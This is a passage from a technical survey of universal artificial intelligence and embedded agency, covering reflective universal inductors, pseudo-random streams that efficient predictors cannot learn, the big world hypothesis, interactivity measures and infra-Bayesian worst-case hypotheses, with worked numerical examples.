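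Meulemans and colleagues also use hypotheses that cover the agent and its environment together, which they call universes. An agent that reasons this way can treat its own choice as evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. If the agent thinks its opponent's move is independent of its own, it expects to get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But if it expects the opponent to make the same move with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected reward of 2.7 and defecting 1.3. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that resemble each other.

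The universal prior provably always creates some connection between an agent's policy and its environment, because a program can reuse code. If two agents run the same 10,000-bit policy, a program for their universe needs to contain that policy only once, so the program is nearly 10,000 bits shorter than one for two unrelated policies of that length.

To ensure that such agents belong to their own class, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle method to universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. They prove that a consistent version exists, and its forecasts converge in every universe in its class. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not have to divide the probability that a machine never answers arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. However,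 all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite horizon. Agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time still belong to the class.

These agents converge to best replies to their own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never try. Agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead can fail to converge even to these replies. Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which such an agent never converges to the best reply, although the true universe is in its class. The proof again uses a dogmatic prior.

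None of these constructions limits the agent's computing time. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. An agent that has to act within a second may be unable to use a hypothesis even if it is true and short.

### A deterministic stream that looks random

Suppose a pseudo-random generator with a 2,000-bit program produces a long stream of bits from a random 256-bit seed. The whole stream has a complexity of at most about 2,256 bits, and the universal predictor makes at most about that many errors, of which the seed accounts for 256. Over the first million bits, its error rate is below 0.23%.

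Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. An efficient predictor must then be wrong about half the time, because a better one could serve as such a test. For example, suppose a predictor guessed 510,000 of a million bits correctly. On real coin flips, the expected number is 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so the bits would almost certainly have come from the generator.

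| Predictor | Shortest description of a million bits that it can use | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Universal predictor | Generator and seed: about 2,256 bits | At most about 2,256 |
| Efficient predictor that knows the seed | Generator and seed: about 2,256 bits | 0 |
| Efficient predictor that does not know the seed | A fair coin and the flips: slightly over a million bits | About 500,000 |

The program that generates the stream is short and fast, but finding the seed takes a very long time. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible seeds, so a computer testing 10^18 per second would need about 10^59 seconds to try them all. The 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimates for the whole universe would be enough for this search, but not to find a 512-bit seed, which has about 10^154 possible values.

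An efficient agent that does not know the seed should therefore model the source as a fair coin, even though the source is deterministic. This model gives each bit a probability of 1/2, and no efficient forecaster can achieve a noticeably lower log loss on average. Suppose the agent can either guess each bit, for a reward of 1 if it is right, or decline and receive 0.6, and it sees the bit in both cases. An agent that has identified the seed guesses every time and earns 1 per step. The efficient agent should decline every time, because guessing earns only about 0.5 on average. After a million steps, its total reward is 400,000 less than that of the optimal policy for its environment, but no efficient policy would have done noticeably better.

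A stochastic hypothesis can describe real chance, missing information or a lack of computing time. Hutter interpreted μ in the first two ways. The third depends on the agent, since a stream that looks like noise to one observer can be predictable to another with more computing time.

This argument assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The argument applies only to seeds chosen at random, since any particular seed can be built into an efficient predictor.

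The agent itself can have a time limit. Hutter's paper that introduced AIXI also described a computable variant, AIXItl, which performs at least as well as any agent with a program of at most l bits and a computing time of at most t per cycle, provided that a proof of that agent's claims about its own value is short enough to find. But AIXItl needs a computing time of order t · 2^l per cycle. For l = 256, the factor 2^l is again about 10^77.

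### When the world is bigger than the agent

An agent can have too little memory for an environment even when it learns easily. In the earlier environment that cycles through 20 rules of 50 bits each in a fixed order, changing rule every 1,000 steps, the universal predictor makes only finitely many errors. Suppose an agent learns each rule after 50 errors but can store only one rule. It has to relearn a rule after every change, so it makes 50 errors per 1,000 steps forever. The environment's complexity is fixed, but to this agent it appears to grow linearly.

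The agent would do even worse if it stopped learning. If it kept the first rule and guessed correctly half the time under the other 19, it would be wrong on 47.5% of steps instead of 5%. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) generalises this point. An agent much smaller than its world may be unable to represent the best fixed solution, and should keep adapting an approximate solution to its current circumstances.

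Researchers often test this idea by setting an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being part of the environment. They consider environments that can simulate any algorithm and in which every part changes by the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours.

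In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, the agent is an automaton inside an unbounded environment. The automaton has a finite internal state, inputs, outputs and a rule for updating its state. Because the environment is unbounded, it is larger than any agent inside it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this setup is equivalent to the usual one in reinforcement learning, where an agent interacts with an environment it can only partly observe.

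They propose that such an agent should maximise its interactivity over the next T steps:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the sequence of inputs and outputs. Interactivity resembles Bialek and colleagues' predictive information, but uses program length instead of entropy. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given the past behaviour. If the next thousand symbols are all zeros, both lengths are small and the interactivity is close to zero. If they are fresh coin flips, both lengths are about 1,000 bits and the interactivity is again close to zero. If they exactly repeat the last thousand coin flips, the first length is about 1,000 bits and the second is tiny, so the interactivity is about 1,000 bits.

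The paper's first theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between αC and C, up to constants, where C is the agent's capacity and α is some fraction below one. The upper limit relies on the claim that the agent's capacity bounds the complexity of its behaviour. This is plausible for the outputs, but the definition of behaviour also includes the inputs. An agent with almost no memory could watch its environment repeat a list of a million random bits, and its interactivity would be about a million. The upper limit therefore seems to require that the inputs add no complexity of their own.

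Program length is uncomputable, so the paper uses prediction error instead. Its measure is the number of errors a predictor would make over the next few steps if it stopped learning, minus the number it would make if it continued. A second theorem is that an agent maximising this quantity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The part about learning follows almost directly from the definition, because the difference is zero if the predictor never changes. It does not follow from the theorem that an agent pursuing ordinary rewards must keep learning forever.

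In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, which were lists of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor forecast them, while a neural network chose actions that were hard to predict without further learning but easy with it. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers increased interactivity considerably, and widening them increased it slightly. Networks with nonlinear ReLU units collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that instability in the training method may explain part of this difference. Because there was no external environment, the experiments test how well learning methods keep adapting but provide no evidence about the size of the real world relative to an agent.

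### Hypotheses that leave something open

A small agent can still hold true beliefs about a large world if its hypotheses do not have to describe everything. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea in infra-Bayesianism, which they introduced in 2020. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. The true environment must belong to at least one of the agent's sets, but no hypothesis has to specify which member it is.

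For example, every second bit of a stream might repeat the bit before it, while the other bits could come from anything, such as a secure generator, an uncomputable source or another agent. As before, the agent earns 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for declining. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the repetition holds, which takes only a few words to describe.

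In the worst case, the source makes any definite guess about a free bit wrong, so such a guess guarantees no reward. Guessing at random guarantees an average reward of 0.5, provided the bit does not depend on the random choice, and declining to guess guarantees 0.6. The agent therefore declines on the free bits and guesses on the repeated ones, which guarantees an average reward of 0.8 per step, however complex the source of the free bits is.

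The agent gets this guarantee by being cautious, which can lower its reward. If the free bits are 1 with probability 0.9, always guessing 1 on them would earn an average of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Over a million steps, half of which involve free bits, an agent with only the broad hypothesis earns 150,000 less than it could. It can avoid this loss by also considering a narrower hypothesis that includes the 90% rate and learning that it fits. But a narrower set is more likely to leave out the true environment, in which case its guarantee no longer holds. The broadest hypothesis, the set of all distributions, always includes the true environment, but in this game it guarantees only the 0.6 that the agent gets by always declining.

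When an agent starts with several such hypotheses, the theory aims to show that its reward eventually approaches at least the worst-case value of any true hypothesis. This requires that the agent can learn which hypotheses to rely on without suffering permanent losses. Considering the worst case makes the agent less willing to press an untested button, but does not tell it whether the button is a trap.
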